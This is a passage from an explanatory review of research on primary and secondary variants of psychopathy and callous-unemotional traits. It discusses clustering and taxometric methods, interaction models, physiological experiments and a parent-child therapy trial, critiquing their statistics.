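A second failure came from a brain-imaging project in New York. Dugré and Potvin (2023), in *Functional Connectivity of the Nucleus Accumbens across Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits*, used parents' ratings of anxiety and CU traits for 1,315 children and young people. When they used the total score on the Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, they found no primary group. They found an anxious group, a group of 45 high in both anxiety and CU traits, and a group of 1,039 that they called typically developing.

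The sample included calm, callous children, but the analysis did not separate them from other calm children. About a fifth of the typically developing group scored above the study's cut-off for high CU traits. Because that group was 23 times the size of the anxious, callous group, it probably contained most of the children with high CU traits.

Dugré and Potvin then repeated the analysis with only the 11 callousness items, such as "Does not care who he/she hurts to get what he/she wants". This time, both variants appeared, with 10.4 per cent of the sample in the primary group and 3.5 per cent in the secondary. The items they dropped, from the uncaring and unemotional subscales, plausibly obscured the variants because children can score high on them without being callous. A lazy child may disagree with the uncaring item "I work hard on everything I do", and a shy child may hide the feelings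 he has.

There were good reasons to prefer the callousness subscale, which is the one most closely associated with the affective side of psychopathy. Still, a researcher who tries two scores has two chances to find the predicted groups. The brain scans did not settle which grouping was better. Dugré and Potvin measured how closely activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure involved in reward, rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain. With either set of groups, they found no differences that remained significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. They found some with a more lenient threshold, including a weaker connection in the secondary group between the accumbens and a region that processes sensations from the body.

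The two variants in this sample also had similar levels of conduct problems, hyperactivity and inattention, according to their parents. Parents in Kahn's clinic also rated the two variants similarly, except on physical aggression. Secondary youths may fight more than primary youths without behaving worse in general.

Dugré and Potvin list two earlier studies that found no primary group and two that found no secondary group. They suggest that the primary variant is easier to find among boys in the justice system, and the secondary variant in clinics that treat both sexes. If so, a study's sample partly determines which variants it reports. The definition matters too. Todorov and colleagues point out that some researchers define the variants by anxiety, some by maltreatment, and others by both.

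### The 2021 review

In *A Systematic Review of Primary and Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits and Psychopathy Variants*, Craig, Goulter and Moretti (2021) reviewed research on people under 18, nearly all of it from the preceding decade. They compared the studies' definitions, samples and statistical methods, then looked for differences between the variants in emotional processing, maltreatment, biological markers and behaviour. They concluded that the evidence supports the distinction between primary and secondary variants and that the two have different clinical features.

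Dugré and Potvin report that in 83.3 per cent of the studies in the review, secondary youths had suffered significantly more abuse, trauma or other childhood adversity than primary youths and controls. This percentage shows how often the difference was significant, but not how large it was. It also weights small and large studies equally, and studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Craig, Goulter and Moretti themselves note that two of the studies had used trauma or abuse both to form the groups and to compare them.

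The review is good evidence that the secondary variant is not an accident of one sample or questionnaire. But Todorov and colleagues' later comparison, which sorted youths with conduct disorder by anxiety alone, found no reliable difference in maltreatment between the groups. The association with adversity is probably real but smaller than the 83.3 per cent suggests, and part of it comes from including trauma in the definition of the variant.

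### Do young people stay in the same variant?

If Ross inherited a weak response to other people's distress, he should have been a primary case at ages 10, 15 and 35. A secondary case might be less stable, because anxiety can subside when the threat ends. The theory includes no prediction about whether the callousness would subside too.

Most studies measure the variants only once, so they can't show what happens to the young people later, but a few have followed them over time. Goulter, Craig and McMahon (2021), in *Primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits in adolescence*, found that the two variants in adolescence were associated with different outcomes in adulthood, both good and bad. *Callous and emotional* reports a survey that assessed 902 school pupils aged 12 to 19 twice, a year apart, and sorted them by callousness and by negative affect, a general tendency to feel bad that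 is broader than anxiety.

The researchers identified five profiles, including one primary profile and two that they regarded as secondary. Callousness was more prominent in one secondary profile, and negative affect in the other. A year later, the pupils with secondary profiles still had more emotional, social and behavioural problems. Because pupils in the negative-affect profile were mainly unhappy, it is unclear whether they belong in a theory of callousness.

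These studies link a young person's variant to later outcomes, but they don't show that he will stay in that variant. A boy could be anxious and callous at 14, have lasting problems as a result, and be calm and callous at 15. *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Children with Conduct Problems*, which followed children into adolescence, describes even studies of later outcomes as scarce. *Latent Profiles of Callous Unemotional Traits and Conduct Problems* (2026), a study of young people at a clinic, still leaves the stability of its profiles to future research.

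Such research will have to allow for errors in sorting. Docherty and colleagues' model gave an average probability of 80 per cent that an adolescent was in the right group. Suppose researchers sorted the same adolescents again a year later with the same accuracy, that the errors on the two occasions were unrelated, and that nobody had changed. Both results would be right for 64 per cent of them (0.8 × 0.8). About 1 per cent would be put in the same wrong group twice. The remaining third would seem to have switched variants.

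The choice of anxiety measure could add to the apparent movement. Docherty and colleagues asked about the past week, which may not be typical. If they had met Ross at 15, a few days after his first arrest, he might have reported sudden fright and a racing heart, as other boys in a cell would, and the software would have placed him nearer to Keith. By the following year he might have been sleeping well again. His anxiety would have moved him from one group to another and back, even though his response to other people's distress had not changed.

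## Whether the clusters are two kinds of people or regions of a continuum

If a bad week can move Ross from one group to the other, the boundary may not separate two kinds of people. Callousness and anxiety might both vary smoothly, with Ross and Keith in different regions of one population and plenty of men in between. Cluster analysis can't rule this out, because it can also divide a smooth distribution into groups.

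### How one smooth distribution becomes two groups

Suppose 1,000 prisoners with high PCL-R totals fill in the trait anxiety questionnaire, and many small influences determine how anxious each man is. Most score in the thirties or forties, and the number of men falls towards the top of the scale, with no gap or second peak. The table compares these invented scores with the counts that one bell curve and a mixture of two would predict.

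| Trait anxiety | Prisoners | One bell curve | Two bell curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 170 | 209 | 176 |
| 30–39 | 400 | 285 | 405 |
| 40–49 | 240 | 288 | 238 |
| 50–59 | 110 | 160 | 105 |
| 60–69 | 55 | 49 | 56 |
| 70 or more | 25 | 9 | 20 |

A single bell curve is symmetrical, so it fits the skewed scores badly. Two curves fit well, one for a "calm" group with 70 per cent of the men and an average score of 35, and one for an "anxious" group with 30 per cent and an average of 52. Adding the second curve lowers BIC by about 72 points, even after the penalty for its three extra parameters, so a researcher would report two groups with great confidence.

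The software would also give Ross, who scores 28, a 95 per cent chance of being in the calm group, and Keith, who scores 58, a 98 per cent chance of being in the anxious one. Published studies often report probabilities this high. In the Berlin sample of Lehmann and colleagues, the average probability for each of the four groups was between 0.84 and 0.94. Such probabilities show that the fitted curves don't overlap much, which can happen whether or not the groups are real.

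Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They were responding to a study that had found four personality types among more than 1.5 million people. They generated scores on two traits from a skewed distribution with a single peak and applied that study's method. The best model had seven components, three of which passed the study's test for a "meaningful" cluster. Skew produced these false clusters only when the two traits were also related to each other.

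Even symmetrical scores can produce false groups if the measures are correlated. Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, simulated 200 people from a single population with scores on eight measures, each correlated with the others at 0.3. They repeated this 1,000 times, and choosing the number of clusters by BIC gave between two and four every time. They also reviewed 191 studies that had clustered people by cognitive or behavioural scores, none of which had concluded that there was only one group.

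The false clusters usually differed in overall level, with one group low on everything, another in the middle and another high. Some groups in psychopathy research fit this pattern, such as the control, moderate-psychopathy and high-psychopathy classes in *Psychopathy in detained boys*. The primary and secondary variants don't, because they are supposed to be similarly callous, with one low in anxiety and the other high. But skew could still produce them, and selecting people for high scores tends to create skew. Far more prisoners score 28 on the PCL-R than 38, so a sample restricted to scores of 27 or more has most of its men near the cutoff and a long tail of higher scores.

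One remedy is to let each group's curve be skewed. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* tested this on a related method that groups people by how their scores change over time. Of the four types of curve simulated, only the most flexible, which allows both skew and heavy tails, kept the rate of false groups below 5 per cent.

### Differences that the sorting creates

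Sorting people by anxiety guarantees a large difference in anxiety. If a researcher splits any bell-shaped set of scores at the average, the averages of the two halves will differ by 1.6 standard deviations. In Ross and Keith's prison, that is a gap of 16 points on the anxiety questionnaire, which would appear even if anxiety had nothing to do with the causes of callousness.

The same split also creates differences in everything that correlates with anxiety. If depression correlates with anxiety at 0.6, the anxious half will be more depressed by almost one standard deviation (1.6 × 0.6). This could account for much of the evidence that secondary groups have worse mental health.

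A finding is not circular in this way if researchers did not use the measure to sort people into groups and anxiety alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The lower IQs and earlier arrests of the aggressive prisoners in the 2004 study by Hicks and colleagues plausibly meet both conditions, as does the physical aggression of the secondary youths in Kahn's clinic. Heritability estimates from twin studies also avoid the problem, because researchers sort the children by their scores but calculate heritability from how alike the twins are. Humayun and colleagues' estimates were therefore not circular, though they gave the two-route theory little support.

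Defenders of the variants rely on differences of this kind, and without them there would be little reason to keep the groups. But such differences don't establish that the groups are two kinds of people. If a shop divided its customers into tall and short, the tall group would have bigger feet on average, even though height is continuous and the shop didn't use foot size to divide them.

The case for two kinds of people would be stronger if another measure, such as the startle response, changed abruptly at the boundary between the clusters. If the response rises steadily with anxiety from the calm men through to the anxious men, a single dimension explains the results. Two groups explain them better if the response is flat within each group and jumps between them.

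### Tests for a category

Taxometric analysis is a set of methods for deciding whether a trait marks off a real category, called a taxon, or varies only in degree. In one method, a researcher ranks offenders by one feature of psychopathy, such as impulsive lifestyle. She splits the ranking near the bottom and calculates how much higher the group above the cut scores, on average, than the group below it on another feature, such as shallow emotion. Then she repeats the calculation as she moves the cut up in small steps. If psychopaths are a separate category, the difference should peak where the cut best separates them from everyone else. If offenders differ only in degree, no such peak appears.

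Early studies seemed to find a category. In 1994, Harris, Rice and Quinsey reported one among 653 mentally disordered offenders, though only in the antisocial features of Factor 2. Another study, of children and adolescents, added 60 juvenile offenders to a sample of mostly school pupils to make a category easier to detect. Mixing such different groups can make a category appear where none exists.

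Edens, Marcus and colleagues (2006), in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath*, applied several taxometric methods to the PCL-R scores of 876 prisoners and people in court-ordered drug treatment. They found no compelling evidence of a category, either in the four facets or in the items that had seemed to reveal one in 1994.

*A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy* (Guay, Ruscio and colleagues, 2007) is the largest of these PCL-R studies. It combined 15 samples of male prisoners from Canada and the United States, with 4,865 men who had complete scores. Of these, 927 scored 30 or more, so a category of psychopaths, if one existed, would have had plenty of members.

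Skewed scores can produce a curve that looks like evidence of a small category. Guay and colleagues therefore simulated two kinds of data with the same sample size, score distributions and correlations as the real data. One kind contained a category and the other contained only dimensions. They then measured how far the real curve lay from each:

index = distance from dimensional curves ÷ (distance from dimensional curves + distance from categorical curves)

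An index below 0.5 favours a dimension over a category. For the four facets together, two methods each gave 0.27, so the curves from the real data were almost three times as close to the dimensional simulations as to the categorical ones. No method produced the peak expected of a category, and the main result was the same in each security level and ethnic group examined.

The result for Factor 1, which includes callousness, was less clear. The index was 0.41 and 0.42 in the full sample, but about 0.60 in two of the subsamples. Guay and colleagues still concluded that both factors are dimensions, and they want lawyers to describe defendants as "high on measures of psychopathy" instead of calling them psychopaths.

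Other measures and age groups have given similar results. Marcus, John and Edens, in *A taxometric analysis of psychopathic personality*, found no category among 309 prisoners who completed a questionnaire. *Youth with psychopathy features are not a discrete class* (2007) found no category among young people either. Kliem, Krieg and colleagues (2021), in *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, tested CU traits in 3,878 ninth-grade pupils. The index was between 0.29 and 0.32 for all four ways of scoring the questionnaire. However, ordinary schools contain few severely callous children, and Kliem and colleagues recommend repeating the test in young people with conduct disorder.

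So psychopathy probably has no natural cut-off, and a man who scores 30 is not a different kind of person from one who scores 29. But these studies compared psychopaths with everyone else. They did not test whether anxious psychopaths form a separate category from calm ones, and the PCL-R doesn't measure anxiety. Guay and colleagues suggest that a mixture of subtypes could even cause the analysis to miss a category. They propose repeating it once without the anxious psychopaths and once without the calm ones.

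### Other ways to divide the high scorers

If callous people fell into two natural groups, different studies should keep finding the same two, but those that cluster offenders by the PCL-R alone do not. Mokros, Hare and colleagues, in *Variants of Psychopathy in Adult Male Offenders*, regard two of their three groups, the manipulative and aggressive men, as forms of primary psychopathy. On this view, the main division among the most psychopathic men lies within the primary variant, and the third group, the sociopathic men, are not psychopaths in the traditional sense. Karpman had divided primary psychopaths in a similar way in 1955, into those who prey on others aggressively and those who live off them passively.

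Lehmann and colleagues chose four groups. A *latent profile analysis of psychopathic traits* among 1,126 male prisoners, using a different questionnaire, found five. These differences make it unlikely that any one solution shows the natural divisions among offenders, though some of the groups may still be real, since the samples and measures varied.

One would also expect the four Berlin groups from cutting two dimensions, Factor 1 and Factor 2, each in half. The groups did differ on outside measures. On an inventory of risks for reoffending, scored from 0 to 54, the psychopathic men averaged 32.7, the sociopathic men 31.4, the callous-conning men 23.2 and the general offenders 19.0.

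The two groups with high risk scores were the two with high Factor 2 scores. The psychopathic and callous-conning men, who had the higher Factor 1 scores, were at higher risk of sexual reoffending than the general offenders, while the sociopathic men were not reliably so. A researcher could predict both results from the two factors without grouping the men. Lehmann and colleagues say that offenders differ in degree, not in kind, and they use "prototypical psychopath" as a description rather than a diagnosis.

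### A group is not a cause

The two-route theory could be true even if there is no gap in the scores. Suppose half of all callous men inherited a weak response to distress, the other half became callous through abuse, and the abused men are more anxious on average. If anxiety has a bell-shaped distribution with the same standard deviation in each half, a chart of all the men's scores will have a single peak unless the two averages are more than two standard deviations apart. Toffalini and colleagues note that the average heights of young men and women differ by nearly two standard deviations. A chart of everyone's height would still show one broad hump.

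Causes can also vary in strength and occur together. A boy might inherit a slightly weak response to other people's distress and also suffer some neglect, and would fall between Ross and Keith. With enough such boys, the scores would be continuous even though two separate processes produced them. Guay and colleagues point out that intelligence scores can also vary continuously although distinct genetic causes contribute to them.

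A gap between the clusters would also not prove that there were two causes. Kliem and colleagues write that a category can come from a specific cause or from a "developmental bifurcation", a point at which similar children begin to develop differently. Kimonis describes a spiral in which a child's outbursts make his parents harsher, which makes the outbursts worse. If most families either recovered quickly or got steadily worse, few children would end up in the middle. Researchers would then find two distinct groups, even though the same process had shaped both and the children had differed only slightly at the start.

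A gap can also come from the choice of sample. If a researcher combined calm pupils from one school with highly distressed boys from a psychiatric ward, she would find a clear division in anxiety that reflected only where she had recruited them.

### Testing the interaction without forming groups

Researchers can test the theory's predictions without assigning anyone to a variant. They keep callousness and anxiety as continuous scores and use both to predict a third measure, such as how much a person sweats when he sees someone in pain. The equation is

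response = a + b × C + c × A + d × (C × A)

C and A are callousness and anxiety, measured in standard deviations from the average. The intercept, a, is the response of a person who is average on both. The coefficient b is the effect of callousness at average anxiety, and c is the effect of anxiety at average callousness. The interaction, d, is how much the effect of callousness changes when anxiety rises by one standard deviation.

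Suppose a = 50, b = −6 and c = 2. Ross and Keith are both two standard deviations above average in callousness, but Ross's anxiety is 1.4 standard deviations below average and Keith's is 1.6 above. The table gives their predicted responses with and without an interaction.

| | Ross | Keith |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interaction (d = 0) | 35.2 | 41.2 |
| Interaction (d = 3) | 26.8 | 50.8 |

If callousness and anxiety don't interact, each extra standard deviation of callousness lowers the response by 6 points in calm and anxious men alike. Keith responds more than Ross only because anxious people in general respond more, so dividing callous men into variants would explain nothing more. If the two traits do interact, each extra standard deviation of callousness lowers the response by 10.2 points among men as calm as Ross, but by only 1.2 among men as anxious as Keith. Callousness would predict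 a weak response mainly in calm people, as the theory expects if secondary psychopaths can still react to distress.

The same method can test suspected causes. If abuse produces the secondary variant, callousness should be more closely related to maltreatment among anxious people than among calm ones. Todorov and colleagues found tentative signs of this pattern when they compared whole samples, but a proper test requires individual scores.

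Continuous scores also keep more information. Marcus, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2006), in *Is Antisocial Personality Disorder Continuous or Categorical?*, found that the disorder is a dimension and warned that sorting people into those with and without it usually reduces statistical power. For example, splitting a bell-shaped score at its median weakens its correlations by about a fifth, which reduces precision as much as discarding roughly a third of the sample.

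However, measurement error makes interactions hard to detect. If callousness and anxiety are unrelated and the questionnaire for each has a reliability of 0.8, the reliability of their product is only 0.64. If the CU measure were as unreliable as the one in Kahn's clinic study (0.51), the product's reliability would fall to about 0.41. A study would then need many more participants to find the same effect.

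The outcome measure can also hide an interaction. If most calm men hardly sweat in the experiment, callousness can't lower their response much further. The effect of callousness would then look small in these men, although according to the theory it should be largest in them.

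## Experiments and treatments that compare the variants

Laboratory experiments can measure outcomes without relying on what people say about themselves. Suppose a psychologist shows Ross and Keith a photograph of a crying child and records how their bodies react. If Ross inherited a weak response to other people's distress, he should react less than an ordinary prisoner. Keith was supposedly born able to respond, so he should react at least as much as an ordinary prisoner. If Blair's revised theory is right, the same should be true when the men themselves are threatened, for example with an electric shock.

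Kimonis's stress model makes the firmest prediction about Keith, because it starts with an oversensitive child. The numbing theories are less definite and allow two results. If Keith has shut off his feelings completely, he should react as weakly as Ross, and the experiment would not distinguish them. If he has only lost awareness of feelings that his body still has, he might startle normally and report feeling nothing.

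Researchers comparing the variants also need to test offenders with few psychopathic traits. If they find only that people with secondary psychopathy react more than people with primary psychopathy, they can't tell whether the primary group reacts too little or the secondary group too much.

### Attention to distressing pictures

Kimonis and colleagues gave an attention test to the incarcerated boys whom they had sorted by anxiety in 2012. Two pictures appeared on a screen for a quarter of a second, one above the other, and then an asterisk replaced one of them. The boy pressed a key to show where the asterisk was. People respond faster when it appears where their attention already is, so a boy who is drawn to a picture of a crying child will be quick when the asterisk replaces that picture. The score is

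facilitation = average time after two neutral pictures − average time when the asterisk replaces a distressing picture

A boy who takes 500 milliseconds after neutral pictures and 470 after distressing ones scores 30.

The primary group had 122 boys and the secondary group had 43, and 127 of these 165 did the test. The secondary boys paid more attention to distress than the primary boys, by 0.71 standard deviations (d = 0.71), although the two groups had similar CU scores. The groups didn't differ in their attention to pleasant pictures, such as puppies.

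The published effect size is probably too high. It matches the result of a formula for groups of equal size (2 × 2.34 ÷ √43, from the reported t test), but the primary group was much larger. The other reported statistics imply a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. One secondary boy's score of 361 milliseconds would also have raised his group's average by about 10 milliseconds; no primary boy scored above 114.

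Neither variant differed reliably from the comparison offenders, who fell between them (d = 0.22 for the primary group and 0.50 for the secondary). The study is therefore evidence that the variants differ, but not that the primary boys had a deficit. Kimonis and colleagues point out that the comparison boys varied widely, perhaps because many were anxious or aggressive, and such boys tend to notice distressing things.

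In the whole sample, anxiety was unrelated to attention to distress. This slightly supports the theory because it may reflect an interaction between callousness and anxiety, which the study didn't test. In an earlier study of 88 detained boys, Kimonis, Frick and colleagues had found no overall relationship between CU traits and attention to distress. Opposite responses in the two variants could have cancelled out, or there may have been no effect to detect.

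Noticing distress is also different from feeling sympathy. Physically abused children pay too much attention to angry faces and have trouble looking away, presumably because an angry face at home means danger. Maltreated children are less likely to comfort an upset playmate and more likely to withdraw or attack. Kimonis and colleagues suggest that an easily upset child may be too overwhelmed to learn from someone else's distress. Keith might therefore notice a crying girl sooner than most boys but not comfort her.

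### Startle, shock and loud noise

Most people blink harder at a sudden noise when they are looking at something unpleasant, an increase researchers call startle potentiation. Kimonis, Fanti and colleagues (2016), in *Affective startle potentiation differentiates primary and secondary variants of juvenile psychopathy*, measured it in 238 incarcerated boys. The 46 boys with the primary variant showed less potentiation than the 42 with the secondary variant, and less than two groups with few psychopathic traits, one maltreated and one not.

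This is the best experimental support for the theory, because the primary boys responded less than both the secondary boys and ordinary offenders. But the study grouped the boys by their scores for CU traits, aggression and maltreatment, not anxiety. The result could simply mean that maltreated boys startle more. If so, the maltreated boys with few psychopathic traits should have startled as much as the secondary boys. Kimonis reports that they startled 0.65 standard deviations less, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

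Joseph Newman and his colleagues had found a similar pattern in adult offenders, whom they sorted by anxiety. Psychopathic men with low anxiety had weak fear-potentiated startle and were poor at learning to withhold punished responses. Psychopathic men with high anxiety did not show these problems.

An experiment on fear conditioning found the opposite. Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, showed Wisconsin prisoners two abstract images, one of which always ended with an electric shock. They measured how much more each man sweated at the shock image than at the safe one. The final sample had 31 men with PCL-R totals of 20 or less and 19 with totals of at least 30. The researchers split the 19 high scorers into 10 with low anxiety and 9 with high anxiety.

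All the groups learned which image predicted a shock. Among the psychopathic men, those with low anxiety had the larger skin response (d = 0.75, p = 0.068). That difference is not reliable on its own, and its size is uncertain because the reported t value implies a d nearer 0.95. But the interaction between psychopathy and anxiety across all 50 men was significant (p = 0.03) and went against the theory. Schultz and colleagues suggest that the low fear in earlier studies may have come from secondary psychopaths.

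The method could have hidden a deficit in the primary group, because each man chose his own shock, at a level he called painful but tolerable. If men in this group feel shocks less than other people, they would have picked stronger ones, and their responses to the warning might then have looked normal. The experiment also concerned the men's own pain and not a victim's, so it didn't test Blair's original theory.

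Gao and Raine (2024), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Callous-Unemotional Traits in Community Youths*, tested anticipation differently, by having adolescents in New York watch numbers count down from 12 to 0, knowing that a very loud burst of noise would follow. The pandemic cut the project short, leaving 92 participants from a group of 340 children. Gao and Raine took the third with the highest CU scores and split them at the median for anxiety, which gave 13 primary and 16 secondary cases. Another 16 adolescents were low on both CU traits and anxiety.

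In the last second before the noise, heart rate was 3.8 beats a minute higher than before the countdown in the control group and 1.7 beats lower in the primary group (d = 0.93). It was 1.1 beats higher in the secondary group, which did not differ reliably from either. Skin responses didn't differ reliably between the groups, but the primary adolescents described the task as less intense than the others did.

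Gao and Raine had predicted that hearts would speed up more in the primary group than in the control group, but the primary group's hearts slowed instead. In early experiments by Hare, psychopathic people's hearts had sped up more than other people's, which some researchers interpreted as a way of coping that softens the effect of a threat. Gao and Raine attribute the slowing to another kind of coping, through the part of the nervous system that calms the body. If both a faster and a slower heart can count as protection against threat, heart rate is a useful test only when researchers predict the direction beforehand, as Gao and Raine did.

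*Social exclusion evokes different psychophysiological responses* reports that physical arousal rose more in people with secondary traits than in those with primary traits when they went from resting to being included in an activity. But the study defined those traits by two parts of a psychopathy questionnaire rather than by anxiety, so it provides little evidence about the variants.

### Voices, faces and brain scans

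The variants have differed less clearly in tests of emotion recognition. In a 2009 study by Bagley and colleagues, adult offenders listened to sentences and named the emotion. When only the tone of voice conveyed the emotion, primary psychopaths made more errors than non-psychopathic men, and secondary psychopaths fell in between without differing reliably from either group. When the words conveyed the emotion and the voice was flat, both variants did worse than the non-psychopathic men. The largest difference between the variants, for sadness, was not significant (d = 0.41).

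Bennett and Kerig tested emotion recognition in the delinquent youths whose numbing they had measured. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* reports that the primary group was better than youths with few CU traits at recognising anger, and the secondary group was better at recognising disgust. These results don't support Blair's theory, which predicts that the primary group would be worse at recognising fear and sadness. They don't refute it either, because the test measured recognition and not feeling.

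Brain imaging comes closer to measuring a response. Kimonis describes a study by Meffert and colleagues in which the relationship between CU traits and the right amygdala's response to fearful faces depended on trauma. Callous youths who had been maltreated responded more strongly than those who had not. This study tested the interaction itself, though with trauma instead of anxiety. Sethi, McCrory and colleagues (2018), in *Primary and Secondary Variants of Psychopathy in a Volunteer Sample*, also concluded that the variants have different neurocognitive mechanisms. Their use of volunteers reduces the chance that the differences come from prison or psychiatric care.

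The scans by Schultz and colleagues do not fit this account well. Psychopathic prisoners had a stronger left amygdala response to the shock image than other prisoners did. In the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to regulate emotion, the primary group's activity resembled the pattern for expressing fear, while the secondary group's resembled the pattern for suppressing it. A man who has learned to numb his fear might show the secondary group's pattern, so the numbing theory explains this experiment better than Kimonis's model does. But researchers can interpret activity in one region in several ways, and the secondary group had only nine men.

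### Which results have held up

The table compares the four experiments on attention and bodily responses for which group sizes are available.

| Study | Measure | Primary and secondary cases | Sorted by | Secondary compared with primary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimonis and colleagues, 2012 | Attention to distressing pictures | 122 and 43, of whom 127 were tested | Anxiety | More attention |
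| Kimonis and colleagues, 2016 | Startle during unpleasant pictures | 46 and 42 | Maltreatment | Stronger |
| Schultz and colleagues, 2016 | Sweating at a shock signal | 10 and 9 | Anxiety | Weaker, not quite significant |
| Gao and Raine, 2024 | Heart rate before a loud noise | 13 and 16 | Anxiety | No reliable difference |

The two larger studies favour the theory and the two small ones don't. A study with groups of 10 and 9 people has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or more. For the countdown study the figure was about 1.1, and for the startle study about 0.6. It would be reasonable to give the larger studies more weight, but they also used unpleasant pictures, whereas the small studies threatened the participants themselves. Perhaps the variants respond differently to upsetting scenes but not to personal danger.

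Nobody has shown this by giving the same people both kinds of test. Kimonis, whose teams ran both of the larger studies, wrote in 2023 that other researchers had not yet replicated findings of this kind in young people. The closest to a replication is the startle result, which resembles Newman's in adults. The cortisol results are inconclusive because the secondary group's levels relative to the primary group's varied with the children's age and the time of day.

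Small groups also make part of the prediction too easy to satisfy. The theory predicts that the secondary variant will respond "normally or strongly", so a study supports it whenever secondary cases and controls don't differ. Gao and Raine found no difference with 16 secondary adolescents, but a moderate deficit could go undetected in a group that small. To show that a response is normal, researchers need enough people to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

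### Why treatment might separate them

If the variants have different causes, a treatment aimed at one cause should help one variant more. Karpman thought psychotherapy could help only secondary psychopaths. In his view, the primary psychopath offered a therapist "virtually nothing to work with" and was like a bear, which can be trained but cannot acquire a conscience. Porter also thought people who had switched off their feelings might recover them.

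This reasoning applies best to trauma-focused therapy, in which a patient works in a safe setting, facing memories or reminders of his trauma until they frighten him less. If Keith became cold to protect himself from fear, he might need the coldness less as the fear subsides. Ross has no such fear for the therapy to reduce. A full recovery is less certain under Kimonis's model, because years of stress may have damaged Keith's body in ways that outlast the fear.

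In 2023, Kimonis knew of only one published study that had compared the variants in treatment. *Treatment Outcomes of Children with Primary Versus Secondary Callous-Unemotional Traits* (Fleming, Neo and colleagues, 2023) followed 45 Australian children aged 3 to 7 with conduct problems and high CU traits. The 17 with clinically high anxiety formed the secondary group, and the other 28 the primary group.

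Their treatment was a version of Parent-Child Interaction Therapy, in which a therapist coaches a parent while the parent and child are together. It had three phases of seven sessions:

- parents practised being warm and responsive;
- they learned to use calm, predictable time-outs, along with tokens that rewarded good behaviour; and
- they taught the child to recognise other people's emotions and respond to them.

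Fleming and colleagues, following Karpman and Porter, predicted that the programme would help secondary children more than primary children. One might expect the opposite, because the programme's designers had the primary variant in mind, with its supposed indifference to punishment and distress, and practice at noticing distress could even make an oversensitive child worse.

Parents rated the children before, during and after treatment, and again three months later. The table gives each group's average starting score and the weekly change estimated by the statistical model. Higher scores are worse on every measure except affective empathy.

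| Parents' rating | Primary, start | Secondary, start | Primary, weekly change | Secondary, weekly change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggression | 72.5 | 83.4 | −0.18 | −0.36 |
| Number of problem behaviours | 22.5 | 27.7 | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 58.8 | 74.1 | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| CU traits | 35.8 | 39.1 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Affective empathy | −5.8 | −3.1 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

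The secondary children improved faster on the first three ratings. CU traits also fell in both groups, at rates that didn't reliably differ (p = 0.65). Affective empathy didn't reliably improve in either group.

### A worse start or a better response?

The secondary children also had more severe problems at the start. In the model, their aggression scores began 9.8 points higher than the primary children's, and the gap narrowed by 0.18 points a week. Families who finished treatment took about 36 weeks, so the three-month follow-up came at about week 49. By then the two groups were nearly level, with the secondary children's scores still about 1 point higher (9.8 − 0.18 × 49).

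The children in the secondary group might have partly caught up without treatment. Parents tend to seek help when things are at their worst, and extreme ratings are usually followed by milder ones. If Keith's mother had filled in the questionnaires after a terrible week when he was five, she might have rated him as both very anxious and very aggressive. That would have put him in the secondary group with a high starting score. If the next assessment had followed a more typical week, his lower score would have looked like rapid progress.

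Over 36 weeks, aggression fell by about 13 points in the secondary group and 6.5 in the primary group. This analysis had no untreated comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the therapy. If the secondary group would have improved by 7 points without treatment and the primary group by 0.5, the therapy would have produced the same benefit in both groups, about 6 points.

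Counting how many children recover can mislead in the opposite direction, by making treatment look more effective for the primary group. The two groups' scores for CU traits fell at similar rates, but the secondary group had started about 3 points further above the clinical cut-off. At follow-up, 58 per cent of the primary children who had finished treatment scored below the cut-off, compared with 36 per cent of the secondary children. At most 12 secondary children finished treatment, so one more or one fewer recovery would have changed their percentage considerably.

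The same problem affects research that doesn't separate the variants. Fleming and colleagues note that children with CU traits generally benefit from treatment but have worse conduct problems than other children both before and after it. A clinician looking only at final scores could wrongly conclude that therapy hadn't helped them. Thøgersen, Bjørnebekk and colleagues (2021) found that CU traits did not predict the outcome for 407 adolescents in family therapy (*Callous-Unemotional Traits Do Not Predict Functional Family Therapy Outcomes for Adolescents*).

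The secondary children's tantrums, arguing and defiance increased again between the end of treatment and the follow-up, while the primary children's improvement lasted. Fleming and colleagues think the programme may have confused parents, who first learned to ignore angry outbursts and later learned to respond to their child's emotions. A parent who sometimes gives attention to a tantrum can end up rewarding it.

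The relapse may look larger than it was because the researchers described it using fitted parabolas, which must eventually turn upwards after a fall, even if the children's behaviour has only levelled off. At follow-up, 73 per cent of the secondary children who finished treatment were in the normal range on the oppositional scale, compared with 84 per cent of the primary children. This is a small difference for groups of this size.

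The results for callousness are the most relevant to the two-route theory, and they don't support Karpman's expectation. Primary children became less callous according to their parents, so they were not beyond help, and secondary children did not improve more. But the margin of error is wide. Over 36 weeks, the fall in the secondary group's CU scores could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 points larger than the primary group's to 2.5 points smaller.

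Parents also knew their children were in treatment, and they may have noticed better behaviour without any change in the children's feelings. Affective empathy did not improve, which would fit that explanation, though researchers have criticised the questionnaire that measured it.

Fleming and colleagues did not test trauma-focused therapy or ask whether the children had suffered trauma, so some of the secondary group may have been anxious for other reasons. They suggest that calm, predictable time-outs could still help a child who associates discipline with shouting and blows, because each one gives him a chance to learn that nothing frightening follows. To test this, researchers would have to record each child's history of abuse, measure his fear during the treatment, and check whether his callousness declined after his fear did.

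## How different component failures can produce the same callous behaviour

A child may be callous because he is afraid, takes no notice of other people, misreads their faces, or reads them correctly and feels nothing. His parents would see much the same behaviour in each case, but treating his fear will make him kinder only if fear was the cause.

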